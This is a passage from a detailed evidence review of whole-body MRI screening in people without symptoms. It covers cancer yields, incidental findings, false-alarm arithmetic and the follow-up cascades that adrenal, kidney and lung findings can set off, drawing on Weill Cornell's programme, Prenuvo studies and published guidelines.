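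The scan takes 45 to 55 minutes and produces several kinds of image. T1-weighted and T2-weighted images help radiologists tell fat, fluid and solid tissue apart. Diffusion-weighted images show where water cannot move freely, as in many tumours. Radiologists also check extra images of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, and women have an additional view taken of the pelvis. The programme normally uses no injected contrast, because contrast can cause allergic reactions and its gadolinium can remain in the brain and bones, with uncertain long-term effects. Some people therefore need a second scan with contrast to clarify the first. MRI also shows the lungs poorly, and the standard report includes this limitation.

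Radiologists then sort each finding into one of three categories:

- no follow-up required
- follow-up required, not critical
- follow-up required, critical

A more detailed system, ONCO-RADS, already exists for whole-body scans of people with inherited cancer syndromes. It grades each body region from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer). Weill Cornell does not use it, because it has no grade for important findings that are not cancer, such as an aortic aneurysm.

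Under follow-up rules, a thyroid nodule leads to an ultrasound scan, and a brain aneurysm to a referral to a neurologist or neurosurgeon. Small bright spots in the brain, which half of people in their forties have, need no further imaging if there are no symptoms, and neither do worn spinal discs. Such rules stop individual doctors from following up every finding, but they can also create work. Kierans and colleagues put the frequency of tiny pituitary growths at 10–30%, and under their rule everyone with one is sent for a hormone assessment.

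The rules also have gaps. Many existing guidelines are for ultrasound or for scans with contrast, so Weill Cornell has had to adapt them, and some findings fit no guideline. A 38-year-old with no symptoms had a 1.4-centimetre lump in the stomach, which a CT scan suggested might be a tumour. An endoscopy and biopsy showed that it was misplaced pancreatic tissue. The patient went through all these tests even though the programme had expert readers and a careful protocol.

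Kierans and colleagues stress the value of earlier scans, which a hospital is more likely to have than a stand-alone clinic. They cite a study of more than 1,000 reports on abdominal CT and MRI scans, in which checking earlier images could have avoided 4.1% of the recommendations for more imaging or intervention. They think the benefit is probably larger for whole-body MRI, where incidental findings are common, but no published study has tested this. If the true figure for whole-body MRI is near 4%, earlier scans will do little to shorten the list of findings.

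The programme's handling of results may be its clearest improvement on what some customers get elsewhere. Kierans and colleagues describe a woman who received her report through an online portal at 8.30 in the evening, a day or two before her consultation. It mentioned an aneurysm in the artery to her spleen. She searched online, came to believe she had a 10% chance of imminent death, and drove to an emergency room. When a report needs no action, Weill Cornell sends it during business hours, with the names and contact details of people who can answer questions. A language model matches each finding to a plain-English explanation, and a nurse practitioner and a radiologist check the draft.

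Results from the first 18 months, covering about 160 patients, are less encouraging. Around 90% had some finding, and about 30% had one that was not inherently worrying but needed follow-up, the same proportion that Davenport and Reeder warn about. The sample is small and the definitions may differ, but there is no sign yet that supervision reduces how often people need more tests. It may still make those tests better chosen and less frightening.

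### The reply to critics

In July, Guniganti and Kierans (2026) answered critics of the programme in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*. To the objection that 97% of scans produce incidental findings, they reply that only 10–25% are clinically significant or need follow-up. In their earlier article, this was a percentage of findings, not people. Most people have more than one finding, so their chance of needing follow-up can be higher. A person with two findings, each with an independent 15% chance of needing follow-up, has a 28% chance of needing it for at least one. Guniganti and Kierans expect the rates to fall as guidelines for scans without contrast improve. They also say that most findings cause little distress when staff explain them well, but they base this on their own experience rather than measurement.

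They concede in their reply that there is not enough evidence to screen low-risk people in general with whole-body MRI. They would rather select people at higher risk, using family history, genetic tests, blood tests and AI analysis of large datasets. Their position is quite close to Davenport's, except that Weill Cornell already scans people who can pay while the research continues.

In comments to RSNA, Manjiri Dighe of the University of Washington objected that insurers pay for the follow-up and that healthy customers may take appointments from patients who urgently need an MRI for cancer treatment. Her hospital offers whole-body MRI to specific patients but does not favour it as a screening test for everyone, though she supports radiologists in setting safeguards. Guniganti would like a professional society to form a committee on best practice. Such a committee could make the scans safer,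 but customers might see its guidance as an endorsement.

A supervised programme will not settle whether the scans save lives. Guniganti says Weill Cornell cannot afford to offer 10,000 scans as part of a trial and can learn from its own patients in the meantime. Those patients' records can show how often a finding leads to a biopsy and how many biopsies find cancer. But without a similar group of people who were not scanned, they cannot show whether scanning helped anyone live longer.

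### Putting AI into proven programmes first

Supporters of trials need not oppose AI, and could ask hospitals to use it first in organised programmes such as mammography, where early results are encouraging. These programmes already record later cancers and deaths, and researchers can randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without AI while changing nothing else. A new whole-body scan changes the test, the people tested and the diseases sought at once, so the cause of a bad result would be hard to identify.

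The history of whole-body CT gives this approach some support. KevinMD's *Whole body MRI screening* (2026) points out that several parts of the scan later proved useful as separate tests, including lung cancer screening and CT examination of the colon. Whole-body MRI might follow the same path, one organ and one risk group at a time. But people with cancers that have no screening programme would gain nothing for years.

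AI could also make a proven programme worse if the extra cancers it found were mostly harmless. Silverberg reported a more general concern from Jha, who debated Sodickson on whole-body MRI at a radiology conference in 2024. Jha said that better detection does not necessarily improve outcomes and may mean "we just get better at finding things".

### The questions in dispute

| Question | Cheap, repeated scans | Trials first | Supervised use |
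|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Count every treatable condition, not only cancer | Count only disease that early treatment improves | Count findings that need follow-up under agreed rules |
| Harm of follow-up | Patients can ignore or watch unlikely findings | Doubtful findings are hard to ignore, and biopsies and surgery injure people | Counselling, earlier scans and fixed rules can limit it |
| Benefit of early detection | Probably large for some people | Unknown until trials count deaths | Unproven in low-risk people, more likely in high-risk groups |
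| Effect of AI | Fewer false alarms, through comparison with a person's own past | Perhaps only more findings, so test it in proven programmes | Cheaper scans, clearer reports and better selection of patients |
| Value of repeats | Each scan makes the next easier to interpret | Repeats may mean lifelong monitoring of harmless findings | Useful for watching a known finding, but the best interval is unknown |
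| Cost | Will fall as scanners get cheaper | Falls partly on insurers and on patients waiting for scans | Patients pay now, and insurers may pay later for selected groups |
| Who must prove what | Critics should show harm, not assume it | Sellers should show benefit first | Radiologists should collect evidence while they scan |

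## What whole-body scans find in people without symptoms

Supporters and critics of whole-body MRI agree that it finds cancer in one or two of every 100 people without symptoms. They disagree about how good that rate is and how many other people get a worrying result for each cancer found. There is no randomised trial, so researchers rely on follow-up of volunteers and customers, often for only a short time.

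### How many cancers the scans find

In 2025, João Martins da Fonseca and colleagues pooled ten studies of whole-body MRI with 9,024 participants, 1.57% of whom had a confirmed cancer (Hall, 2025, *New Meta-Analysis Says Whole-Body MRI ‘Lacks Significant Diagnostic Yield’*). Doctors took biopsies from 2% of participants in one study and 22% in another, and the share of biopsies that found cancer ranged from 5% to 57%. None of the studies reported whether the scans helped people live longer.

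Tools for Practice's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening* (2026), a Canadian evidence summary for family doctors, adds that the better studies with more than 1,000 people found cancer in about 1.2% of participants. It also explains that researchers can't properly calculate the scan's sensitivity or specificity because they have rarely checked how many people with a clear scan had cancer anyway.

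Zugni, Padhani and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (WB-MRI) for cancer screening in asymptomatic subjects*, reviewed twelve earlier studies covering 6,214 scans. They found a confirmed cancer rate of 1.1% and reported that 30% of people needed further investigation. The 30% figure is less reliable than it looks because only 3,331 people had usable data, and 2,500 of them were in a single German study. In the other studies, the share ranged from about 10% to 68%, with the highest figure from a study of 22 people. Only five of the twelve studies used whole-body diffusion-weighted images, which are now standard, so today's scans may perform differently.

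A third review, *Whole-body MRI for preventive health screening* (Kwee and Kwee, 2019), pooled twelve studies and estimated false positives at 16%. Only six of the studies reported false positives, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 66%, so the estimate is nearly useless. Doctors had verified only about one in eight of the serious or unclear findings. No study had checked for more than five years whether people with clear scans stayed well.

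Prenuvo's own figure is higher, at 2.2%. It comes from Polaris, a study of 1,011 people scanned at one Canadian clinic in 2022, 22 of whom had cancers that the scan detected. *Noncontrast screening whole body MRI with diffusion-weighted imaging for multi cancer detection* (Westgate, Nayeri and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41 people had a biopsy purely for diagnosis, and about half of these biopsies found cancer. The researchers estimated afterwards that 64% of the cancers were still confined to one place and 36% had spread. They followed patients up by phone after a median of 14 months, without full medical records, so the study cannot show how many extra scans and appointments came before the biopsies or instead of them.

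Leaving out the 18% of participants who had come because of specific symptoms would change the yield only slightly, to about 2.3%, because about 19 of the 22 cancers were in the other participants. The small number of cancers is a bigger source of uncertainty. With only 22, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.3%, a range that includes da Fonseca's pooled estimate.

Prenuvo also advertised a "99.8% negative predictive value" (NPV), meaning that almost everyone with a clear result was free of cancer. Two participants later had breast cancers that the scan had missed. But only 24 of the 1,011 people were known to have cancer, so telling everyone they were healthy, without scanning them, would have been right 97.6% of the time. The figure also counts a missed cancer as a correct all-clear if it caused no trouble within about a year. Three Prenuvo employees, Chodakiewitz,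 Durand and Exuzides (2025), in *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI*, call the number "a proxy metric rather than a formal diagnostic NPV".

### Why nearly everyone has a finding

The share of people "with a finding" ranges from a few percent in some studies to 97% in others, mostly because researchers counted different things. *Applying ONCO-RADS to whole-body MRI cancer screening in a retrospective cohort* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a Taiwanese study, shows this effect within a single group of 2,064 people without symptoms. Two radiologists, who did not know who had turned out to have cancer, graded the scans using ONCO-RADS, the five-point scale of cancer risk that Weill Cornell decided against.

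| ONCO-RADS category | Meaning | People | Share with confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0 | – |
| 2 | Very likely benign | 1,984 | 0.1% |
| 3 | Probably benign | 37 | 5.4% |
| 4 | Probably cancer | 35 | 42.9% |
| 5 | Very likely cancer | 8 | 75% |

Counting findings of any kind, 100% of these people had at least one. The share falls to 3.9% if only categories 3 to 5 count, and to 2.1% if only categories 4 and 5 do. Cancer was confirmed in 1.2%.

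The grades support Alexander's argument that patients could safely ignore unlikely findings. The cancer rate in category 2 is far below his rough 3% threshold for a biopsy, and the rates in categories 4 and 5 are far above it. Category 3 is just above the threshold, though its 5.4% represents only two people. The two radiologists also agreed closely. However, they had 17 and 8 years' experience of reading MRI, and their images used injected contrast, which commercial scans usually lack. Ten of the 44 lesions in the top two categories had no further investigation at the hospital, so the real cancer rates in those categories may be higher.

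Prenuvo uses ONCO-RADS alongside its own scale for Clinically Significant Diagnoses (CSD). On the CSD scale, grades 1 and 2 need no action, grade 3 needs a clinician's review, grade 4 needs prompt tests and grade 5 needs urgent attention. A dangerous brain aneurysm would be graded 1 on ONCO-RADS, because it is not cancer, but 5 on the CSD scale.

Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs*, applied both scales to 81,786 Prenuvo customers. They found something of grade 3 or higher in 61%, most often in the spine, liver or thyroid, but grade 4 findings in 4.5% and grade 5 in 0.3%. They conclude that only about 5% of customers need a diagnostic work-up, but that figure depends on what doctors do about grade 3 findings. Many of those were thyroid nodules, and under Weill Cornell's rules a thyroid nodule leads to an ultrasound scan.

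The Prenuvo series is by far the largest, but it has no confirmed outcomes. Findings in ONCO-RADS categories 4 or 5 occurred in 2.2% of customers. These are suspected cancers, so the figure is not comparable with the 2.2% of people in Polaris who had confirmed cancer. In Taiwan, about half the people in these categories had cancer. If the same were true of Prenuvo's customers, the scans would have found cancer in about 1.1% of them. Suspicious findings were 15 times as common in people aged 75 and over as in those under 35, so the average yield is a poor estimate for young customers.

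Prenuvo also reported that 93% of people in a series of more than 3,000 had a previously undiagnosed finding. This figure is often attributed to the wrong study. Kierans and colleagues attribute it to the 1,011 people in Polaris, but Applied Radiology's *Prenuvo Shares Early Results from Whole-Body MRI Trial, Highlighting Preventive Potential* (2025) makes clear that it comes from the larger, separate series. The company classified 29% of "these" as needing follow-up or treatment, without specifying whether it meant people or findings.

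Reviews that count only potentially serious findings report rates at the low end of the range. Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, estimated that 3.9% of people without symptoms have such a finding. Including findings of uncertain seriousness more than triples the estimate. Of 234 potentially serious findings with a known final diagnosis, only 48 proved serious.

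| What the researchers counted | Share of people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 95% | Zugni and colleagues |
| Any finding new to the patient | 93% | Applied Radiology |
| CSD grade 3 or higher | 61% | Datta and colleagues |
| Serious or unclear findings | 32% | Kwee and Kwee |
| Findings that need investigation | 12–30% | Tools for Practice |
| Potentially serious findings, including uncertain ones | 12.8% | Gibson and colleagues |
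| Potentially serious findings only | 3.9% | Fred Hutch, citing Gibson |
| Suspected cancer | 1.8% | Zugni and colleagues |
| Confirmed cancer | 1.1–2.2% | Zugni and colleagues, Westgate and colleagues |

In Kwee and Kwee's review, serious or unclear findings were about twice as common in studies that added images of the blood vessels or colon (50%) as in those that did not (23%).

Prenuvo's *Deconstructing the False Positive Narrative in Whole-Body MRI Screening* objects to calling all these findings false positives. It gives the example of a liver mass that looks like a harmless overgrowth of normal tissue. The radiologist says so and recommends a scan with contrast, which confirms it. The first reading was correct, so counting it as an error seems unfair. This is a reasonable point about radiologists' accuracy, but the patient still needed a second scan for something harmless. The number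 of people sent for more tests is more useful for judging the burden of screening than the number of mistakes.

### How many checks add up to an alarm

Even very accurate checks produce many false alarms if there are enough of them. Suppose a scan consists of *k* separate checks, one for each organ or disease, and each correctly clears a healthy person with probability *s*, its specificity. If errors in one check are independent of errors in the others, a healthy person passes all of them with probability *s* multiplied by itself *k* times. Therefore

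chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − *s*^*k*.

If a scan makes one check with 99% specificity, a healthy person has a 1% chance of a false positive. With 30 such checks, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. Prenuvo's 3,000-person series covered 49 organs and body systems, and one check of each at the same specificity would raise the chance to 39%. To keep the chance to 5% over 30 checks, each would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

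Geneticists met the same problem when they began to run thousands of tests at once. Kohane, Masys and Altman warned in *The Incidentalome* that doctors who pursued every unexpected genetic result would expose patients to needless tests. Shaywitz recalled a panel of 10,000 genetic tests. If each test has a 0.01% false-positive rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

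In practice, errors are not fully independent. A person who moves in the scanner may get several doubtful spots at once, so the same number of false alarms is spread over fewer people. The average number of false alarms per person is still *k* × (1 − *s*), or 0.3 for 30 checks at 99% specificity.

Radiologists can keep false alarms low if they flag only what looks like cancer. In the Taiwanese study, 22 people without confirmed cancer had a category 4 or 5 finding, about 1% of everyone scanned. Thirty independent checks, each with 99% specificity, would produce far more false alarms. But three of the 24 people with cancer had nothing above category 3, so flagging only categories 4 and 5 would have missed them. A more cautious approach sends many more people for tests. The rates in Zugni and colleagues' review imply that about 27 people had findings that needed investigation for every confirmed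 cancer. In da Fonseca's more recent pooled data, 12% of people needed more tests, or about eight for every confirmed cancer.

### The comparison with mammography

Da Fonseca and colleagues called the 1.57% yield modest. Chodakiewitz and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal, noting that mammography finds cancer in 0.4–0.5% of screens and that CT finds lung cancer in about 0.8–1.1% of high-risk smokers. They argued that a yield of 1.6–2.2% is "at least comparable, and in some cases superior". Their arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes whole-body MRI look better than it is.

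A first scan can find cancers that have built up over several years. Suppose that 0.4% of a group develop a detectable cancer each year and that these cancers take four years to cause symptoms. On the day of the first scan, 1.6% of the group have one. A second scan a year later can find only the 0.4% that are new. National figures for mammography include many women who have had mammograms before, so they partly reflect the lower rates found in repeat scans. The lung comparison is fairer because the letter uses first-round results from a Danish trial.

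Mammography also looks for one kind of cancer, whereas whole-body yields add together cancers of the prostate, kidney, lung, thyroid and other organs. Whole-body scans seem to find far fewer breast cancers than mammography does. Only 13% of the suspicious findings in Prenuvo's female customers were in the breast. If women had suspicious findings at the overall rate of 2.2%, about 0.3% had one in the breast, and some of those would not have been cancer. That is below mammography's rate of 0.4–0.5%, which counts only actual cancers.

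Customers also choose to have the scan, which could raise or lower the yield. Some have a reason to worry. In Taiwan, 42% had a family history of cancer, and 18% of Polaris participants came with general concerns, in addition to the 18% with symptoms. But people who can afford the scan may be healthier than average. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the yield may not apply to people who would come only if a national programme invited them.

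Unlike the letter, Prenuvo's *Whole-Body MRI vs Traditional Cancer Screening* calls comparison with individual tests a "category error". It instead adds up the yields of mammography, colonoscopy, lung CT and cervical screening, and gets a total of about 1.3–2.4%, similar to whole-body MRI. But this total does not describe any real group of people, because men do not have cervical screening and most people have not smoked enough to qualify for lung CT. The article argues more convincingly that established programmes raise their yields by selecting people at higher risk, and that whole-body MRI can find cancers for which no screening programme exists. In Polaris, 68% of the detected cancers had no screening programme.

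None of these yields measures benefit. More than half of the suspicious findings in Prenuvo's male customers were in the prostate, where harmless cancers are very common, so a scan could raise its yield simply by finding more of these harmless cancers. A low yield can also result from successful prevention, because colonoscopy and cervical screening let doctors remove abnormal tissue before it becomes cancer. Kwee told RSNA that other screening programmes have found many more cancers without reducing overall deaths.

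### People with inherited risk

Guidelines in Britain and elsewhere advise yearly whole-body MRI for adults with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, even if they feel well. People with the syndrome have a harmful variant of the *TP53* gene and about an 80% risk of cancer by age 70. *Evaluation of whole-body MRI for cancer early detection in Li-Fraumeni syndrome* (Sodde, Hyder and colleagues, 2025) reports on 325 scans of 75 adults with the syndrome in Manchester over 12 years.

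The scans found nine of the participants' 17 cancers, including seven at an early stage. The other eight were found between scans, on average about eight months after a normal result, and most were already advanced. Excluding cancers present at the first scan, sensitivity was 43% and specificity 95.5%. Sensitivity was low partly because two of the missed cancers were leukaemias, which MRI is poorly suited to finding early, and some of the others may have grown after the scan. Harmless findings on 27% of scans led to 53 further tests, none of which found cancer. *Whole-Body MRI Surveillance*, a Swedish study of people with the same inherited risk, also reported more harmless or unclear findings than cancers.

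With Manchester's sensitivity and specificity, 51% of positive scans would be correct in a group where 10% have cancer, but only 13% would be in a group where 1.5% do. Sodde and colleagues think their results would probably be unacceptable in a programme for the whole population, but people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome have more to gain from an early warning. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which 89% of Li-Fraumeni patients under surveillance were alive after five years, compared with 60% of those not under surveillance. The study was not randomised, and lead-time bias may explain part of the gap.

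### What the scan misses

Prenuvo's *Healthcare with humans in mind* lists many limitations of its whole-body scan. The scan can generally detect a cancer about a centimetre across, though the limit is lower in the brain and higher in the chest. It may miss cancers in the lining of the mouth, throat and gut, and it cannot detect bowel polyps. It does not examine the heart, the smaller blood vessels of the brain or very small lung nodules. Prenuvo tells customers that the scan does not replace breast imaging, colonoscopy, cervical screening or lung CT for people at high risk. Those tests cover the same four cancers as Britain's organised screening programmes.

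The breast images are particularly weak. Prenuvo's scan lacks the injected contrast that the American College of Radiology requires for accredited breast MRI, according to *Whole-body MRI and cancer screening*, by two radiologists at Fred Hutch, a cancer centre in Seattle.

Lungs are also difficult to image with MRI, though it can show some small nodules. Fong, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Significant Pulmonary and Mediastinal Findings in Patient Driven MRI Whole Body Screening*, found nodules in the lungs or the centre of the chest on about 3% of 118,019 Prenuvo scans. The typical lung nodule was seven millimetres across. Only 232 scans, about 0.2%, showed a lung lesion suspicious for cancer, typically 17 millimetres across. The study did not establish how many were cancer, or how many cancers the scans missed.

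Researchers find more of the cancers that MRI misses when they also use other tests. Everyone in the Taiwanese study also had a thyroid ultrasound, and 38% had a chest CT within a month of the MRI. Ultrasound led to the diagnosis of a seven-millimetre thyroid cancer, and CT led to the diagnosis of a nine-millimetre lung cancer. Neither was visible on MRI, and without the extra tests both people would probably have been counted as correctly cleared. Missing the thyroid cancer might have done no harm, since many small ones never cause trouble. But Fred Hutch's *Pricey whole-body MRIs don’t add up* (2025) warns that a scan that misses a cancer can give false reassurance, and a woman who trusted a clear whole-body scan might put off her next mammogram. Both cancers that Polaris is known to have missed were in the breast.

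## What follows an incidental finding

A whole-body scan usually produces a list of findings, and someone then has to decide which to pursue. Doctors have written detailed rules for the most common kinds. The next steps and their risks depend heavily on the organ, as adrenal masses, kidney masses and lung nodules show.

### Adrenal masses

The adrenal glands sit on top of the kidneys and make hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline. The best estimate of how often healthy people have adrenal masses comes from China, where 25,356 people had an abdominal CT scan as part of a health check. Doctors found an adrenal tumour in 1.4% of them, and the rate rose from 0.2% in the youngest adults to 3.2% in those over 65, according to Fassnacht, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2023), in *European Society of Endocrinology clinical practice guidelines*. Radiologists find more masses when they look harder. In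 *An Adrenal Incidentaloma*, researchers re-read the CT scans of 356 hospital patients and found adrenal masses in 12%, compared with only 7% in the original reports.

Most of these masses are harmless. Fassnacht and colleagues put benign growths of the gland's outer layer at 80–85% of the total, adrenal cancer at 0.4–4%, and other cancers, mostly spread from elsewhere in the body, at 3–7%. They warn that these figures may be biased by how patients entered the studies, and the share of cancers is probably lower among people who feel well.

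Size is a rough guide to whether an adrenal mass is cancerous. *Adrenal Incidentaloma Controversial Size Recommendations* cites an American consensus from 2002, which found adrenal cancer in 2% of masses up to 4 centimetres, 6% of those between 4 and 6 centimetres and 25% of larger ones. The European guideline also uses density, which CT measures in Hounsfield units (HU) on a scale where water is 0. Fat lowers the density, and a uniform, fatty mass is benign.

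| Appearance on CT without contrast | Size | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10 HU or less | Any | No more scans |
| Uniform, 11–20 HU | Under 4 cm | Another scan at once, or one after 12 months |
| Uneven, or above 20 HU | 4 cm or more | Usually surgery |
| Any other combination | Any | Specialists decide, usually after another scan |

Someone whose mass first appeared on an MRI may therefore need a CT scan, which, unlike MRI, uses X-rays. The guideline also recommends a hormone test for everyone with an adrenal mass. The patient takes the drug dexamethasone at night, and a laboratory checks whether their cortisol has fallen by morning. *The Landmark Series* (Owei and Wachtel, 2025) gives this test a specificity of 60–80%. Among 100 people whose masses make no extra cortisol, 20 to 40 would therefore get a false alarm and need further hormone tests.

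A biopsy seldom settles whether an adrenal mass is cancer. At one large hospital, biopsies detected only half of the adrenal cancers in patients with no known cancer elsewhere. About 2.5% of adrenal biopsies cause complications such as bleeding or a collapsed lung, and if the mass makes adrenaline, the needle can set off a dangerous surge in blood pressure. Fassnacht and colleagues therefore advise against biopsy unless the patient has had another cancer, so the remaining options for a suspicious mass are more scans or surgery.

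### Kidney masses

Kidney cysts are common and usually easy to dismiss. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, 10% of 229 people had a simple cyst, and radiologists recommended follow-up for only one of them. Solid masses are harder to judge because imaging cannot reliably separate benign ones from cancers. Up to 30% of kidney masses no more than 4 centimetres across are benign, according to *A modified Delphi consensus statement on the role of biopsy*.

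*When to Intervene in Renal Masses* notes that American and European guidelines prefer partial nephrectomy, which removes the tumour and spares the rest of the kidney. In a British audit, 20% of these operations led to complications, and 4% led to major ones. A needle biopsy is much safer, with complications in about 2.5% of cases, and it gives a diagnosis 89% of the time.

For a rough comparison based on these figures, suppose 100 people have small kidney masses, 30 of them benign. If surgeons operate on everyone, 30 people have an operation they did not need, and about six of them have a complication. If everyone has a biopsy first, and it identifies 89% of the benign masses, about 27 people avoid surgery. That prevents five or six surgical complications, but the biopsies cause two or three, mostly minor. The benefit is smaller if doctors already select patients well. *A National Study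 of the Rate of Benign Pathology After Partial Nephrectomy* found that only 12% of partial nephrectomies for suspected early cancer in the Netherlands removed benign tissue.

Biopsy results seem to influence treatment. *Safety and Diagnostic Efficacy of Image-Guided Biopsy of Small Renal Masses* followed 167 patients. After biopsy, 40% had surgery and 37% had conservative treatment. But a biopsy cannot show whether a cancer is overdiagnosed. Doctors now find more than half of kidney tumours while they are small, yet this has had little effect on deaths from kidney cancer, which suggests that some operations for real cancers are unnecessary too. Some patients with small kidney cancers choose to have them monitored instead of removed.

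### Lung nodules

Reported rates of incidental nodules on chest CT range from 2.5% to 56.3%, and the share that prove malignant ranges from 5% to 25%. *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* (Brims, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation in malignancy largely to differences in who was scanned. The guide, written for doctors in Australia and New Zealand, uses a formula called the PanCan model to estimate the chance of cancer from features of the patient and the nodule, rather than going by size alone. If the chance is below 6%, the patient has another CT scan after 12 months. If it is between 6% and 30%, the scan is after three months, and above 30% the patient goes straight to a specialist clinic.

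The guide uses thresholds much as Alexander proposed, but it lets patients wait at probabilities well above his rough 3%, because growth over a few months can show whether a biopsy is worth its risks. A cancer may spread during the wait, but a biopsy can also be dangerous. Mandrola's patient nearly died during the biopsy of a harmless nodule.

Some nodules, such as small triangular lymph nodes near the lining of the lung, need no follow-up. Doctors can dismiss a solid nodule once it has been stable for two years, but a hazy one only after five. In a study that Brims and colleagues cite, care that departed from guidelines cost almost twice as much and exposed patients to more radiation without improving cancer diagnosis.

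### How long the cascades are

In Gibson and colleagues' review, about one in five potentially serious findings with a known final diagnosis proved serious. Lung cancer screening also produces incidental findings, because a chest scan shows the heart, part of the thyroid and the top of the abdomen. Ledda, Milanese and colleagues (2025), in *Pros and cons of reporting incidental findings in lung cancer screening*, report that up to 94% of participants have an incidental finding and that 2–13% need further evaluation. Only 0.05–0.5% turn out to have a cancer outside the lungs, and nobody has shown that finding those cancers early saves lives.

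Most follow-up tests are noninvasive. In one reviewed study, ultrasound was the follow-up test in 245 of 303 cases. *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis* describes 94 hospital patients with incidental findings, of whom 23 had more imaging, four had a biopsy and three had surgery, or about one invasive procedure for every 13 patients. The rate would probably have been higher if doctors had not ignored the radiologists' recommendations in 45 cases.

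Estimates of the cost vary widely. Further scans for incidental findings cost an average of $12.67 per participant in an Italian lung screening trial, and a pilot programme in West London put the total cost of reporting such findings at £5.69 per participant. In another study, incidental findings accounted for 46% of the money paid for each screened patient. That figure included treatment as well as tests, which probably explains part of the difference, since a few expensive operations can cost more than a large number of cheap ultrasound scans.

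Some follow-up is useful. The West London programme referred about one participant in ten to a family doctor, mostly for signs of heart or lung disease. Doctors changed treatment in 38% of the heart cases and 13% of the lung cases. The participants were smokers and former smokers, who have more to gain from such a warning than most people who buy a whole-body scan.

### A group with few unnecessary operations

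The strongest evidence that doctors can limit the harm comes from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Between 1998 and 2023 it enrolled 925 people with a high inherited risk of pancreatic cancer and checked them with MRI, CT or an ultrasound probe passed down the throat. Most had repeat tests, over a median of four years. In *The Clinical Significance of Extrapancreatic Incidental Findings Detected During Pancreas Surveillance* (2025), Saba, Abou Diwan and colleagues counted the findings outside the pancreas that led to tests or treatment.

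Sixty-eight people, or 7.3%, had at least one such finding. Doctors diagnosed ten cancers, eight of them at the earliest stage, and eight precancerous growths. Seventeen people without cancer were treated, but Saba and colleagues judged that only three had been overtreated. Two had their gallbladders removed and one lost part of a kidney, all for benign growths. One other patient had a complication from kidney cancer surgery, a bulge in a damaged artery, which doctors repaired two weeks after the operation.

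The doctors' restraint probably explains much of this record. They did not investigate simple cysts, silent gallstones or small adrenal nodules unless they looked unusual. When they did investigate, they often began with the least invasive test. A low-dose chest CT was enough to settle all five cases of lung nodules, and an ultrasound was enough for three ovarian cysts. Regular appointments may also have made waiting easier, because nobody had to decide everything at once.

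The researchers' counting method also kept the numbers down. They left out common findings such as fatty liver, which about a quarter of the group had, even when these led to further tests or treatment. They counted an operation as overtreatment only when the tissue was benign. Five of the ten cancers were in the kidney, and one of those was only six millimetres across when surgeons removed it in an open operation. If any of the five would have stayed harmless, removing it was also overtreatment. The only surgical complication was in one of these five patients. Kidney cancer was no more common in the cohort than national figures would predict, which is reassuring, but five cases are too few to rule out overdiagnosis.

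The rate of three in 925 may not apply to whole-body MRI, even if the doctors are equally careful. Those three people were about 4% of the 68 who had a finding that needed attention. If 30% of whole-body scan customers have such a finding, and doctors overtreat the same share of them, about 13 in every 1,000 customers would be treated needlessly, compared with three in every 1,000 people at Johns Hopkins. The true number could be lower if the findings on whole-body scans are milder.

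### Findings that nobody follows up

Doctors can also do too little. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* examined 15,347 CT scans from one emergency department and found 25 unknown cancers that nobody had been looking for. Doctors failed to recognise 36% of these during the patient's first visit. Ten doctors who took a standard test of reading scans performed about equally well, so individual skill did not seem to be the main problem. Some of the cancers were hard to see, and circumstances in the department made others easier to miss. New patients who went home without another appointment were the most likely to be lost to follow-up.

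Patients drop out of follow-up too. In the West London programme, 159 people agreed to see their family doctor about a finding, but only 91 did. A review of studies on adrenal masses found that a median of 34% of patients had the recommended imaging and 18% had the hormone tests. Cascades can therefore look shorter in studies of actual care than they would be if everyone followed the guidelines.

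A recommendation from the radiologist was the factor most consistently linked to better follow-up of adrenal masses. Owei and Wachtel describe one centre where a standard report template increased both testing and referrals. Elsewhere, software that searched the text of radiology reports for important adrenal nodules increased hormone testing sevenfold and adrenal scans threefold. This helps patients with a treatable tumour, but because the usual cortisol test has so many false positives, software that sends more people for it will also lead to more cascades of further tests for people who don't have excess cortisol.

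### Worry and reassurance

Studies have found little sign that whole-body scans cause lasting distress, though critics often mention anxiety. The largest study, from Germany, compared 2,188 people who had a whole-body MRI with 2,232 who did not. Quality of life and symptoms of depression changed about equally in both groups. A later German study followed the long-term effects in 212 scanned people and 643 others, and also found no evidence of harm, even from being told about incidental findings. Berry, Koh and Miles (2026), in *Provider and patient perceptions on the usage of whole-body magnetic resonance imaging*, reviewed these and six other studies of people without symptoms, and only one of the eight linked incidental findings to distress.

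In that study of 405 Germans notified of a finding, those who believed it was life-threatening were more distressed. Many of them were wrong, as participants agreed with radiologists about which findings were life-threatening hardly more often than chance would predict. About a quarter of those who had known nothing about their condition beforehand could not understand the notification letter, compared with 4% of those who already knew all about their condition. Clearer letters might therefore prevent some of the distress, although the study used an unvalidated measure of distress.

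Berry and colleagues also think the larger studies may have missed an effect because they measured general mood rather than worry about cancer. Someone can score normally on a depression questionnaire and still worry about a spot on the liver. Studies of other screening tests have detected the effects of false positives with questions about cancer but not with general ones. Research on people with inherited cancer risk likewise found differences from a comparison group only in answers to questions about cancer.

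The evidence on people who seek out a scan themselves is weaker. Conti and colleagues (2025) followed 121 Italians whose scans had shown something abnormal. Only 61 were still taking part after four years, so the study could easily have missed people who were too upset to continue. It also had no comparison group.

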